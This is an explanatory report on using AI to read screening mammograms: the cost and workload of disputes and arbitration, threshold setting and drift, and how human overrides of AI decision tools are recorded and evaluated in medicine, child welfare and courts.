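*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) uses average salaries of £113,962 for a radiologist and £45,600 for a radiographer, so *w* is 2.5. If radiographers do all the first readings, radiologists do all the arbitration, and each arbitration takes as long as five reads, the limit for the invented set falls from 24% to 12%, and the saving falls from 34% of the time to 14% of the staff cost. Under the same assumptions, at the rates Sharma and colleagues measured, using the AI would cost about 5% more than two human readers. Most services don't divide the work this strictly, and four of the 22 arbitrators in the London study were radiographers.

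The AI also shifts work to the people who are hardest to replace. With the AI, arbitrating the invented set takes as much time as 4,600 reads, compared with 2,000 when two humans read it. Warren and colleagues cite a 30% shortage of clinical radiologists in Britain. A service with that shortage could free many hours of radiographers' time and still need more than twice as much arbitration from its radiologists.

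Disputes also delay results. In a live test at 12 London sites, Kelly and colleagues found that the AI's reading was ready a median of 17.7 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading took a median of 2.08 days. The AI therefore doesn't delay results, but the queue for arbitration might. Suppose the 10,000 cases are a year's work and a weekly arbitration meeting has time for 12 disputes. Two human readers would produce about eight disputes a week. A human and the AI would produce about 18, and by the end of the year nearly 300 people would be waiting for arbitration. The clinic would need to add arbitration sessions before it switches the AI on, even if the AI saves reading time overall.

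### Needless recalls and missed disease

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, put a read at €2.7, the AI's licence at €1.9 per screen and a recall at €370.8, so one recall costs about as much as 137 reads. The next table applies these prices to the invented set, assuming that the arbitrator takes five reads per dispute and decides as well as the tie-breaker in the earlier example.

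| Procedure | Reading and AI | Recalls | Total | Diseased people missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human alone | €27,000 | €213,000 | €240,000 | 20 |
| Believe-the-positive | €46,000 | €402,000 | €448,000 | 10 |
| Arbitration of disputes | €58,000 | €133,000 | €192,000 | 15 |
| Believe-the-negative | €46,000 | €61,000 | €107,000 | 30 |

Arbitration has the highest reading cost but is cheaper overall than one human working alone because it recalls 215 fewer people. It finds 15 more diseased people than believe-the-negative, at an extra cost of about €5,600 each. Believe-the-positive finds five more than arbitration, at an extra cost of about €51,000 each. These totals leave out treatment and the harm of late diagnosis, so the cheapest option isn't necessarily the best.

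Hurrying arbitrators is a poor way to save money, because one needless recall costs about as much as 27 arbitrations. Doubling the time they spend on each dispute is worth the expense if it prevents at least one needless recall in every 27 disputes without missing more cancers.

Small changes in the recall rate can also outweigh the saving in reading. In the invented set, the AI saves 7,400 reads, worth about €20,000, but its licence costs €19,000, so three extra recalls would cancel the net saving. At the London centre that arbitrates only disputes, the recall rate fell by 0.6 percentage points with the AI. In 10,000 screens, that is 60 fewer recalls, worth about €22,000, which is more than the value of all the reading time saved.

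### Economic evaluations

The licence fee also lowers the break-even disagreement rate. If it costs as much as *c* reads, the AI saves money only while

*d* < *h* + (1 − *c*)/*k*

At the Swedish prices, *c* is 0.7. Lyth and colleagues mainly model a different use of AI, in which a second person reads only the 30% of mammograms that the AI scores highest. The share of cases discussed at a conference barely changes (4.0% against 3.9%). For 1,000 women screened from age 40 to 74, this approach saves €20,703 in reading costs, but the licences cost €20,840. The total saving of about €59,000 comes from finding cancers earlier, when they are cheaper to treat.

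They also model a version in which one person and the AI read every mammogram, which cuts screening costs by €8,439. Their totals imply that conferences stay at about 4% of screens and that each costs €10.8 in staff time, as much as four reads. The saving would therefore disappear if the conference rate rose by about seven percentage points. Arbitrations rose by 5.5 points at the London centre that arbitrates only disputes and by nine in the data of Sharma and colleagues, so whether this version saves anything on screening could depend on the assumed conference rate.

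Hill and Roadevin reach a more favourable result for Britain. In their model, one reader plus the AI costs £31.07 less than two readers over the lifetime of each woman invited to screening. Adding the AI to two readers costs £72.79 more, and improves health so little that each extra quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health) costs £317,423, against the £20,000 threshold they use.

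The model averages the cost of arbitration into its price of £25.11 per read, and the AI pathway includes the cost of a second reader only when the first reader and the AI disagree. The paper's one-way tests raise the price of the AI but not the disagreement rate. The price of a read also looks high. That price covers roughly 20 minutes of a radiologist's salary, before overheads and assuming about 1,650 working hours a year, but a read usually takes a minute or less. The AI costs £5.91 per screen, including set-up and supervision. If a read cost anything near the Swedish price, the AI would cost more than the reading it replaces.

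Letting the AI decide alone removes disputes, and in the British model it is the cheapest option, saving £159.55 per woman. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found instead that using the AI alone raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars. The AI missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 under double reading, but it produced 4,097 false positives. The two models use different accuracy figures, and the Singapore model adds a large cost for the AI's false positives, which no arbitrator was there to clear.

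## Setting the AI's threshold to control disagreements

A clinic that can't arbitrate 920 disputes can raise the AI's threshold so it flags fewer people. Suppose the clinic does this in the invented set while the human's readings stay the same.

| | Both flag | Human only | AI only | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diseased, original setting | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Diseased, stricter setting | 66 | 14 | 7 | 13 |
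| Healthy, original setting | 95 | 400 | 500 | 8,905 |
| Healthy, stricter setting | 60 | 435 | 180 | 9,225 |

The AI's sensitivity falls from 80% to 73%, and its specificity rises from 94% to 97.6%. Disputes fall from 920 to 636 a year, or about 12 a week. The weekly meeting, which has time for 12 disputes, would almost keep up instead of leaving nearly 300 people waiting at the end of the year.

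Under the stricter setting, the human and the AI both clear three diseased and 320 healthy people whom only the AI had flagged, so the number of diseased people whom nobody reviews rises from 10 to 13. Another four diseased and 35 healthy people whom both had flagged become disputes, because only the human still flags them.

The clinic shouldn't simply aim for the fewest disputes. An AI set so strictly that it never flagged anyone would disagree with the human only about the 575 people the human flags, which is fewer disputes than at either setting. But the tie-breaker in the earlier example flags only three-quarters of the diseased people in dispute, so the clinic would find 60 diseased people, compared with the 80 the human finds alone.

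The next table applies the same tie-breaker to both settings.

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diseased people flagged by the human or the AI | 90 | 87 |
| Healthy people flagged by the human or the AI | 995 | 675 |
| Diseased people flagged after the tie-break | 85 | 82 |
| Healthy people flagged after the tie-break | 275 | 183 |

Before the tie-break, the stricter setting avoids 107 false alarms for each extra diseased person it misses. After the tie-break, it avoids only about 28, because the tie-breaker would have dismissed most of the AI's false flags. A clinic that considers a missed case as bad as 50 false alarms would choose the stricter setting using the figure from before the tie-break, but the original setting using the figure from after it. The second figure is the right one to use because it is based on the people the clinic actually recalls.

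### Matching the AI to the average reader

Researchers often choose the threshold at which the AI has the same sensitivity or specificity as the average human reader. This is a reasonable starting point, but it ignores overlap, so an AI that finds only the cancers the human finds looks as good as one that finds some the human misses.

A clinic should keep lowering the AI's threshold as long as the extra disease found from the next few flags, after arbitration, justifies the extra false alarms and the arbitrators' time. The best threshold for the reader and AI together can be above or below the one that matches the average reader.

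Also, when the AI's threshold is set to match radiologists on either sensitivity or specificity, the other measure can still differ. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, the AI had almost the same sensitivity as the radiologists who read first (83.6% against 84.3%) but lower specificity (71.5% against 84.5%). After the second reader's decision, the estimated recall rate was about a quarter higher when the AI read first than when a radiologist did.

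*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) compared setting an AI's threshold to match the first readers' sensitivity with setting it to match their specificity. The study used 257,671 mammograms from nearly all the screening in the Region of Southern Denmark between August 2014 and August 2018, and 2,041 of them had cancer found at screening or within the next two years. The AI, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 0 to 10. A threshold of 9.57 matched the first readers' sensitivity of 63.7%, and a threshold of 9.71 matched their specificity of 97.8%. Although the thresholds differed by only 0.14, the AI flagged about 50% more mammograms at the lower one.

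Elhakim and colleagues then replaced the first reader with the AI and kept the second reader's recorded decisions.

| After arbitration | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recalled | Sent to arbitration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 1,509 | 73.9% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Radiologist and AI, matched on sensitivity | 1,555 | 76.2% | 97.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Radiologist and AI, matched on specificity | 1,522 | 74.6% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

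With its threshold set to match a first reader's specificity, the AI alone performed worse than a first reader, with a sensitivity of 58.6%. Paired with a radiologist, it did about as well as two radiologists, although arbitrations rose by 38%. The lower threshold flagged 33 more cancers, with roughly 49 extra false alarms and 90 extra arbitrations for each. Elhakim and colleagues conclude that only the higher threshold would reliably relieve the workforce.

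The weak point is the simulated arbitration. The records contained no arbitrator's decision for disputes that only the AI created, so Elhakim and colleagues simulated an arbitrator with the original arbitrators' average accuracy. At the higher threshold, the AI and one radiologist flagged 109 cancers that had appeared between screening rounds, compared with 30 for two radiologists. Real arbitrators may have dismissed more of these cancers. In London, they dismissed 32 of the 44 such cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged. If Danish arbitrators had dismissed 14 of the 109, the AI and one radiologist would have found fewer cancers in total than two radiologists.

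The two kinds of matching give the same threshold when the AI is exactly as accurate as the readers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, which covers 249,402 screens from the same region and years, found something close to this. When matched on sensitivity, the AI flagged 3.0% of screens, compared with 2.8% for first readers. When matched on specificity, it performed about as well as they did. If the two thresholds are far apart, a clinic has to decide whether matching sensitivity or specificity matters more.

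### Choosing a threshold step by step

A clinic can choose a threshold in this order:

1. Collect local cases with known outcomes.
2. Fix the lowest acceptable sensitivity and the largest number of disputes the arbitrators can handle.
3. Compare candidate thresholds by the final decisions, after arbitration.
4. Test the chosen threshold on new cases.
5. Monitor the results and reset the threshold when necessary.

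The local cases have to resemble the people the clinic will see. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, set thresholds for three AI systems on deliberately unrepresentative Swedish mammograms and applied them to representative ones. When they set the threshold on images from GE machines and used it on images from Philips machines, false positives rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the AI. Setting it on Philips images and using it on GE images reduced the number of cancers found by 13% to 33%. Using only women in their forties to set the threshold more than doubled false positives. Even leaving out women with the densest breasts, a small group, raised false positives by 27% to 35%.

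Follow-up also has to be long enough, because a short one overstates the human readers' sensitivity, as in the London figures. Schurz and colleagues measured the radiologists' sensitivity at 93% with one year of follow-up and 54% with three. An AI matched to the 93% figure would need a very low threshold and would produce many false alarms.

A service with several kinds of scanner may need a different threshold for each. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) studied 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine, using an AI that scores from 0 to 100. With a single threshold of 23, the AI flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. With separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips, it flagged 12.7% of all mammograms, down from 18.6%, and 111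 of the 130 cancers, up from 109.

Separate thresholds didn't solve the problem on the Philips machines, where the AI's sensitivity was 77%, compared with 94% for the radiologists. Blum and colleagues suggest that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some machines. At the single threshold, the AI had missed 12 of the 33 cancers found at screening on the Philips machines. A clinic that looked only at how few cases the AI flagged there might have thought the AI was working especially well.

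The second step is partly a value judgment, which some standard methods leave implicit. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. Their data contain 130 women with cancer and 22,543 without, so one point is 1.3 women with cancer or about 225 without. The index therefore gives one missed cancer the same weight as about 173 false alarms. This helps explain why the AI, even with separate thresholds, flagged twice as many mammograms as the 6.3% that radiologists normally sent to a consensus conference.

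The limit on disagreements should depend on how many cases the arbitrators have time to review, not on the break-even disagreement rate. The London researchers set two limits: the AI could flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and the predicted arbitration rate had to stay below 2.5 times the rate with two human readers. If two humans would disagree on 4% of the invented cases, both threshold settings meet these limits, so the clinic would choose between them based on the sensitivity it wants after arbitration and the number of cases its meeting can review.

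For the third step, the clinic needs decisions about cases that no arbitrator has seen. Arbitrators can review every case that the human or the AI flags at the lowest threshold under consideration, which in the invented set is 1,085 cases at the original setting. Those cases include any dispute that would arise at a stricter setting, so the clinic can work out the results for stricter thresholds without asking the arbitrators again. This assumes that an arbitrator's decision doesn't depend on who flagged the case, which the Stockholm results give some reason to doubt.

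The fourth step is needed because a threshold usually looks better on the cases used to choose it than on others. The Danish and Swiss studies each tested their thresholds on the same mammograms they had used to choose them. Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to split their data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that it takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure performance in one subgroup of women to within five percentage points. A small clinic would have to pool cases with others that use the same scanners.

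### Seventeen workflows in Aberdeen

The evaluation by de Vries and colleagues shows how much the right threshold depends on what the AI is used for. They compared 17 prespecified workflows, using four thresholds numbered from 1 (most specific) to 4 (most sensitive). Two workflows used the AI only for an additional review of women whom the human readers had cleared. Five used it to replace some of the second reader's work, and ten did both. Only one workflow, the additional review at threshold 2, ran live. De Vries and colleagues calculated the results of the others from recorded decisions.

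Routine double reading found 106 cancers, and the table gives changes from that result. The workloads assume that one person does each additional review.

| Use of the AI | Threshold | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 1 | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |
| Replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader both clear the woman | 3 | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
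| Additional review | 1 | +10 | +9.3% | +4% |
| Additional review (live) | 2 | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replaces the second reader when both clear the woman, plus additional review | 3 and 2 | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |

The main workflow, the combination in the last row, uses a different threshold for each job. When the AI helps to clear women, a false flag means only that a second person reads the mammogram as usual, so a sensitive threshold does little harm. In the additional review, a false flag takes up the time of two or three senior readers, so a stricter threshold makes sense.

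The stricter threshold 1 would have cut the additional reviews from 1,345 to 896 and still found ten of the 11 extra cancers. The other 449 reviews led to ten recalls and found one cancer. Whether those extra reviews are worthwhile depends on the service's staffing. If three people reviewed each flag instead of one, the saving in the main workflow would fall from 31% to 19%.

Three other combinations were better than double reading on every measure de Vries and colleagues tested. They detected 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers, with 2.9% to 5.6% fewer recalls and 33% to 36% fewer human readings. But the differences between the best workflows often come down to one or two cancers, so their ranking isn't settled. The calculations also assume that readers would have made the same decisions with the AI in place and a lighter workload.

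### Resetting the threshold during live running in London

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI on new mammograms at two London screening services from November 2023 to February 2024. The AI's results did not affect anyone's care, so the researchers could test whether a threshold worked before any patient depended on it.

They had set the first threshold for each service using mammograms from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, they saw that the AI was flagging far too many women and raised both thresholds. The outcomes weren't yet known, so they used the share of women flagged as a rough guide.

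| | AI flagged, first threshold | First reader, same weeks | AI flagged, new threshold | First reader, same weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

At the first threshold, the AI and the first reader must have disagreed on at least 7% of women in each service, because their rates differed by that much. The new threshold brought the gap just inside the two-point limit at service 1 but left it above five points at service 2. The mix of women varied considerably from week to week, and two weeks may have been too short to set a reliable threshold. A clinic should therefore expect to adjust a new threshold more than once.

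The AI ranked cases as well in the live run as it had in the older mammograms, with an AUC for individual breasts of 0.98 in both. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises without changing that order, but many more healthy women then score above a fixed threshold. A vendor can therefore truthfully report an unchanged AUC while a clinic's arbitrators deal with twice as many flags.

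Kelly and colleagues attribute the change partly to new equipment. In their older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The human readers had also become more specific since 2016, so the AI would have disagreed with them more often even if its scores had stayed the same.

The share of cases flagged is known immediately, but it can't show whether the extra flags are false alarms or cancers. Screening found cancers in only 73 women over the whole live run, and Kelly and colleagues followed cases for three months. They consider eight weeks too short to show that the AI was stable.

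### Scanner changes and model updates

Drift is a change in the images or the patients that shifts an AI's results. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the scanners and their software during the evaluation. Even so, the AI flagged 14.6% of women at threshold 2, compared with 13.0% in older mammograms from the same site. The difference may have come from a software update before the evaluation started, or from natural variation. The vendor had recommended resetting the thresholds beforehand, but the team couldn't fit this into its schedule and approval process.

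A clinic will eventually have to change its scanners, so it needs a way to adjust the threshold afterward. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that aligns the new scores with the old ones. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes it as matching the two distributions of scores piece by piece. Suppose 5% of women scored above 60 on the old scanner and 5% score above 72 on the new one. The method would then treat a new score of 72 like an old score of 60.

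This is quick because nobody has to wait for outcomes. It is safe only if the women are otherwise similar, though. If more of them have cancer than before, perhaps because the pandemic delayed their screening, forcing the scores back into the old pattern would cancel out a real increase. (Roschewitz worked for Kheiron, the company that made Mia, when the paper appeared.)

Adjusting the threshold doesn't help if the AI has become worse at ranking cases. *The silent trial* tested a model for detecting blocked kidneys on new patients without using its answers in their care, and the model's performance dropped sharply. The new patients were younger than those in the original data (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), more of them had a blockage on the right side, and the images looked different. Adding age and side to the model improved the AUC only slightly. A threshold can correct scores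 that are all too high or too low, but a model that confuses healthy and diseased patients needs retraining, and the clinic should stop using it until then.

Laboratory tests can give some warning of scanner problems. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that standard stress tests suggested almost no loss of accuracy on mammograms from different scanners, while real images showed substantial losses. A newer test, which simulates how an image would look from another scanner, predicted the direction of the change in 96% of combinations of model and scanner but underestimated its size, so the clinic still needs real images from its own machines.

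Blum and colleagues point out that updates to the AI can have the same effect, though they didn't measure it. The safest approach is for the clinic to reset the threshold for each new version using stored cases, as it would reset the weights in a score average, and then run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks while only the old one affects decisions.

Monitoring catches large changes much sooner than small ones. At the stricter setting, the AI flags 313 of the 10,000 invented people, or about six a week. If a scanner change doubled that rate, the clinic would probably notice within a month, but disputes would already be rising towards the 920 it had tried to avoid. If the rate rose by a quarter, the clinic would need about five months to distinguish the increase from chance. A clinic with several scanners should count flags separately for each, since a rise on one can hide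 a fall on another.

### A second threshold for very high scores

A clinic can also set a second, higher threshold and recall everyone above it without arbitration. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulates this kind of design using about 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. The AI clears the cases it confidently classes as normal, a "safety net" covers those it confidently classes as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. The simulation assumes that radiologists accept all of the AI's confident answers, so it doesn't show what would happen if they could reject them.

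Suppose that, at the stricter setting, 23 of the 187 invented people flagged only by the AI have very high scores, and three of those 23 are diseased. The tie-breaker from the earlier example would flag about two of the three diseased people and four of the 20 healthy ones. Compared with the tie-breaker, recalling all 23 directly adds about 21 false alarms for each extra diseased person found. If the arbitrator is very sceptical, flagging only a quarter of the diseased people and almost none of the healthy ones, direct recall adds only about nine per extra diseased person. A second threshold for direct recall is therefore most useful where arbitrators dismiss many of the AI's correct flags. It barely reduces the workload, because it removes only 23 of the 636 disputes.

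Drift is more dangerous here because nobody checks the result before the woman receives a recall letter. The upper threshold also has to be set for each type of scanner. In the Swiss study, the median score for cancers found at screening was 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips machines. An upper threshold of 75 would have sent about half of the Siemens cancers straight to recall, but fewer than a quarter of the Philips ones.

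There are also legal and practical obstacles to letting an AI recall women without a radiologist's involvement. Blum and colleagues consider it legally and ethically impermissible. When Kelly and colleagues ran their study, the English screening software required a reason for every recall, which the AI didn't supply.

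## Mandatory review and override records

The English screening software that required a reason for every recall is an example of a common arrangement, in which an organisation leaves the final decision with a person but requires an extra step before that person can go against the AI. The step should make people look again, and it leaves a record that somebody can check later. It also takes effort, which can push people into agreeing with the AI. The table lists the usual designs, from least to most work.

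| Design | What a person does to override the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logged click | Chooses "disagree" while the software stores the name and time | Proposed for software that recommends treatments |
| Reason from a list | Picks one of a few set reasons | Drug-safety alerts |
| Written reason | Types an explanation | A free-text box on the same alerts |
| Supervisor's sign-off | Gets a senior colleague to approve | Child-welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
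| Second person's approval | Gets another person to check the case separately and agree | Biometric matches under EU law, where the check applies to following the AI |

How much a service can ask people to record about each disagreement depends mostly on how often they disagree with the AI. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a design for recording when clinicians override an AI, argues that even ten seconds of structured input is too much in a chronic-care service that handles dozens of recommendations an hour. At 40 recommendations an hour, that input would take almost seven minutes of every hour. In the invented set, spending ten seconds on each of the 920 disputes would take about two and a half hours a year, and spending a minute on a written reason for each would take about 15 hours.

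### Dismissed drug-safety alerts

A doctor who orders a drug has committed to an answer before the prescribing software warns of a problem, so dismissing the warning is an override. These alerts mostly apply fixed rules about drug interactions, allergies and doses and are much simpler than a modern AI, but they have produced some of the largest collections of override records.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies. Prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, and expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. The override rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether people are right to override. A reader who dismissed 98% of the people flagged only by the invented AI could be making no errors.

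A high override rate can also go with poor judgment. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys (78%). Reviewers checked the medical records for 289 of the overrides and judged only 85 appropriate. Forty of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half the alerts, and they overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the others. A clinic with this record would do better to talk to those 40 prescribers than to impose a stricter rule on everyone.

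The reasons prescribers choose from a list are less useful. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, and reviewers judged 158 of them (32%) inappropriate. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 6,551 overrides in a hospital, where doctors dismissed 92% of the alerts.

| Reason given | Primary care | Hospital |
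|---|---:|---:|
| Will monitor as recommended | 43.9% | 33.0% |
| Will adjust the dose as recommended | 16.9% | 27.1% |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 15.7% | 25.7% |
| Free-text explanation | 3.6% | 0.6% |

In the hospital, another 13% of overrides had no reason at all, and in primary care 19.7% had the reason "other".

The most common choice in both places is a promise to monitor the patient. A prescriber can pick it without knowing anything about the patient, and the software always accepts it. Neither study tracks how the choices changed over time, but the lopsided totals are what one would expect if busy people settle on the quickest acceptable option. Some of those prescribers surely did monitor their patients, but the record doesn't show which ones.

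A better list of override reasons would consist of facts that someone can check, such as "Patient has taken both drugs since March." The software could check "will monitor" by looking for the blood test a few weeks later. A clinic should also count how often each person gives the same reason. If one doctor gives the same reason for 95% of overrides, the list is no longer collecting useful information from that doctor.

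### A supervisor's approval in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores a family's risk from 1 to 20 from county records. Screeners review the report and the family's history before running the tool but enter their decision afterwards, so their first judgment is only partly committed.

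According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' review of research (2024), the software now selects "investigate" by default if the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16. It selects "don't investigate" by default if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults, and regularly do. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that closing a high-risk report requires a supervisor's explicit approval, while investigating a low-risk one does not.

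De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports from the months before and after the tool arrived. The county investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but it chose different ones. Among reports that the tool rated high-risk, or would have rated high-risk had it existed, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Staff still overrode many of the labels they saw, investigating 66% of the reports that the software marked as mandatory to investigate. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives 61% for a slightly later period.

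A software fault then provided a rare test of whether people override the right cases. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. Screeners investigated 57% of the reports that had a mandatory label by mistake and 66% of all reports with the label. The rate for correct labels must have been higher than 66%, since that figure includes the mistakes.

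Screeners did better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports with an understated score, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators who decide whether to open a case never see the score, so their decisions are a reasonably independent check.

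This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors, with some limits. The standard was the tool's corrected score, so the results show that screeners noticed bad inputs, but not that they predict harm better than a working tool would. Screeners could also look up the correct data in the county's records, and they had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Most of the mistaken mandatory labels still led to an investigation, though some of those families may have had corrected scores only just below the cut-off.

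### When the extra effort pushes people to comply

The county's review cites interviews in which some screeners felt pressed to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. They also thought the county discounted their feedback on the tool. The department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) has figures that fit this account. After the county adopted a newer version of the tool, it investigated many more of the children labelled high-risk, but the share of investigated children it accepted for services fell by eight percentage points. Extra investigations of families who needed no help would produce that pattern. But acceptance also fell among reports the county must by law investigate, so other policy changes explain at least part of the drop.

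Suppose the reader in the invented set needs approval to clear anyone the AI flagged. To save trouble, she gives way in 30% of those disputes, whether or not the AI is right, and so flags three more diseased people and 150 more healthy ones. If she also needs approval to keep flags the AI disagrees with, and gives up 30% of those, she clears three diseased people and 120 healthy ones. The clinic then flags 80 diseased people and 525 healthy ones, compared with 80 and 495 without the AI. As with revision of a committed reading, the extra step helps only if people give way more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

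Supervisors could also make things worse by approving every override. A programme can check for this by counting how many overrides each supervisor refuses. If a supervisor refuses none in a year, their sign-off is only adding delay.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight, one of which is that reviewers working under a throughput target can override the AI without harming their careers. An employer can easily break this condition by accident. If a manager ranks staff by cases closed per hour, and each override takes two minutes longer than agreement, the ranking will penalise the people who disagree most, including those who are usually right.

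### Judges and risk scores

Judges in many American courts see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial, but they don't have to follow it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in which judges followed its recommendation 70% of the time.

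Judges' use of scores can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions in response to a risk tool, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that judges in Virginia first changed their sentencing in response to a risk score and later relied on it less. A study covering only the first few months after a tool is introduced will probably overstate its effect.

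Overrides can be unfair even if the scores are not. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. But in Allegheny County, the gap between Black and white children with the same score narrowed by 2.7 percentage points, or 46%, after the county introduced its tool. Two of the three researchers who measured this had built the tool. Overrides can also correct a tool. Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and their departures from it prevented some of the increase.

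Some judges override well. *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study of 62 judges in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of misbehavior. The sample is small, so this is suggestive at best, but it shows the value of recording the reason for each override. A court could discover that "lives out of state" is a poor reason and tell its judges.

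People can accept a score and still override it because of other factors. Judges in Virginia also weighed factors such as a defendant's age, and child-welfare screeners consider how serious the allegation is and whether someone has recently investigated the family. A record should therefore show whether the person thought the score was wrong or accepted it but decided on other grounds. Outcomes can test an override based on disagreement with the score, but they can't settle whether one made on other grounds was justified.

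### What a useful record contains

Recent designs for AI systems mostly agree on what to store. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a protocol for people who supervise AI agents, keeps the agent's original version, the change, the result, the reviewer, the reason and the time. It also records whether the person reworded the agent's decision or replaced it, since frequent rewording suggests a problem with presentation and frequent replacement suggests a problem with judgment. *Learning from Disagreement* adds that the software should record what the clinician did instead, because a rejection alone doesn't show what the clinician preferred, and should attach the patient's outcome when it becomes known.

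A choice between "accept" and "override" may also be too coarse. In the air traffic control example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the controller can modify the AI's recommendation, ask someone else to verify it, switch off a function or escalate to technical support.

These are designs, not records of use. For one of the 1,290 flags that the Aberdeen reviewers dismissed, an entry might look like this, with invented details:

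| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 04417, 6 October 2026 |
| Committed reading | Normal, reader 07, 09:14:05 |
| AI's answer | Flag, left breast, score 61 (threshold 54), stored at 08:51:40 |
| AI version | 3.2 |
| AI's answer first displayed | 09:14:20 |
| Final decision | Normal, reader 07, 09:16:02 |
| Reason | Score wrong: calcium deposit at the marked spot, same size in 2023 |
| Reviewer | Reader 02 agreed at 11:40:15 after seeing both answers |
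| Chance of a random extra check | 1 in 10; not chosen |
| Outcome | Pending; next screen due October 2029 |

The recorded times show that the reader committed before she saw the AI's answer and spent 102 seconds on the dispute. A final decision two seconds after the AI's answer appeared would suggest that she hadn't looked. Once the outcome is known, the recorded version shows which software it applies to. The clinic also needs to record cases where the person and the AI agreed, or it can't calculate how often they disagree.

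### Estimating whether overrides help

A clinic can count overrides the way it counts revisions. The net gain from overrides, compared with always following the AI, is the number in which the person was right minus the number in which the AI was right. In screening, missed cases count for more.

Suppose the reader accepts 100 of the 510 AI-only flags in the invented set, including four of the ten diseased people, and overrides the other 410. Her overrides spare 404 healthy people a needless test but dismiss six people who are ill, so she avoids about 67 false alarms for each case she misses. If a missed case is as bad as 50 false alarms, her overrides do more good than harm.

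As with feedback to arbitrators, though, missed cases are discovered much later than false alarms. Of the six diseased people she dismissed, perhaps one has developed symptoms by the end of the year. The record then contains one known error and 409 apparently correct overrides, five of which were also misses, along with 96 false alarms among the flags she accepted. That would encourage her to override even more often.

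Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. In Allegheny County, when a screener closes a report, nobody visits the family. After the county adopted the tool, the share of investigated reports that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%. That is encouraging, but it can't show whether screeners were right to close the reports they closed.

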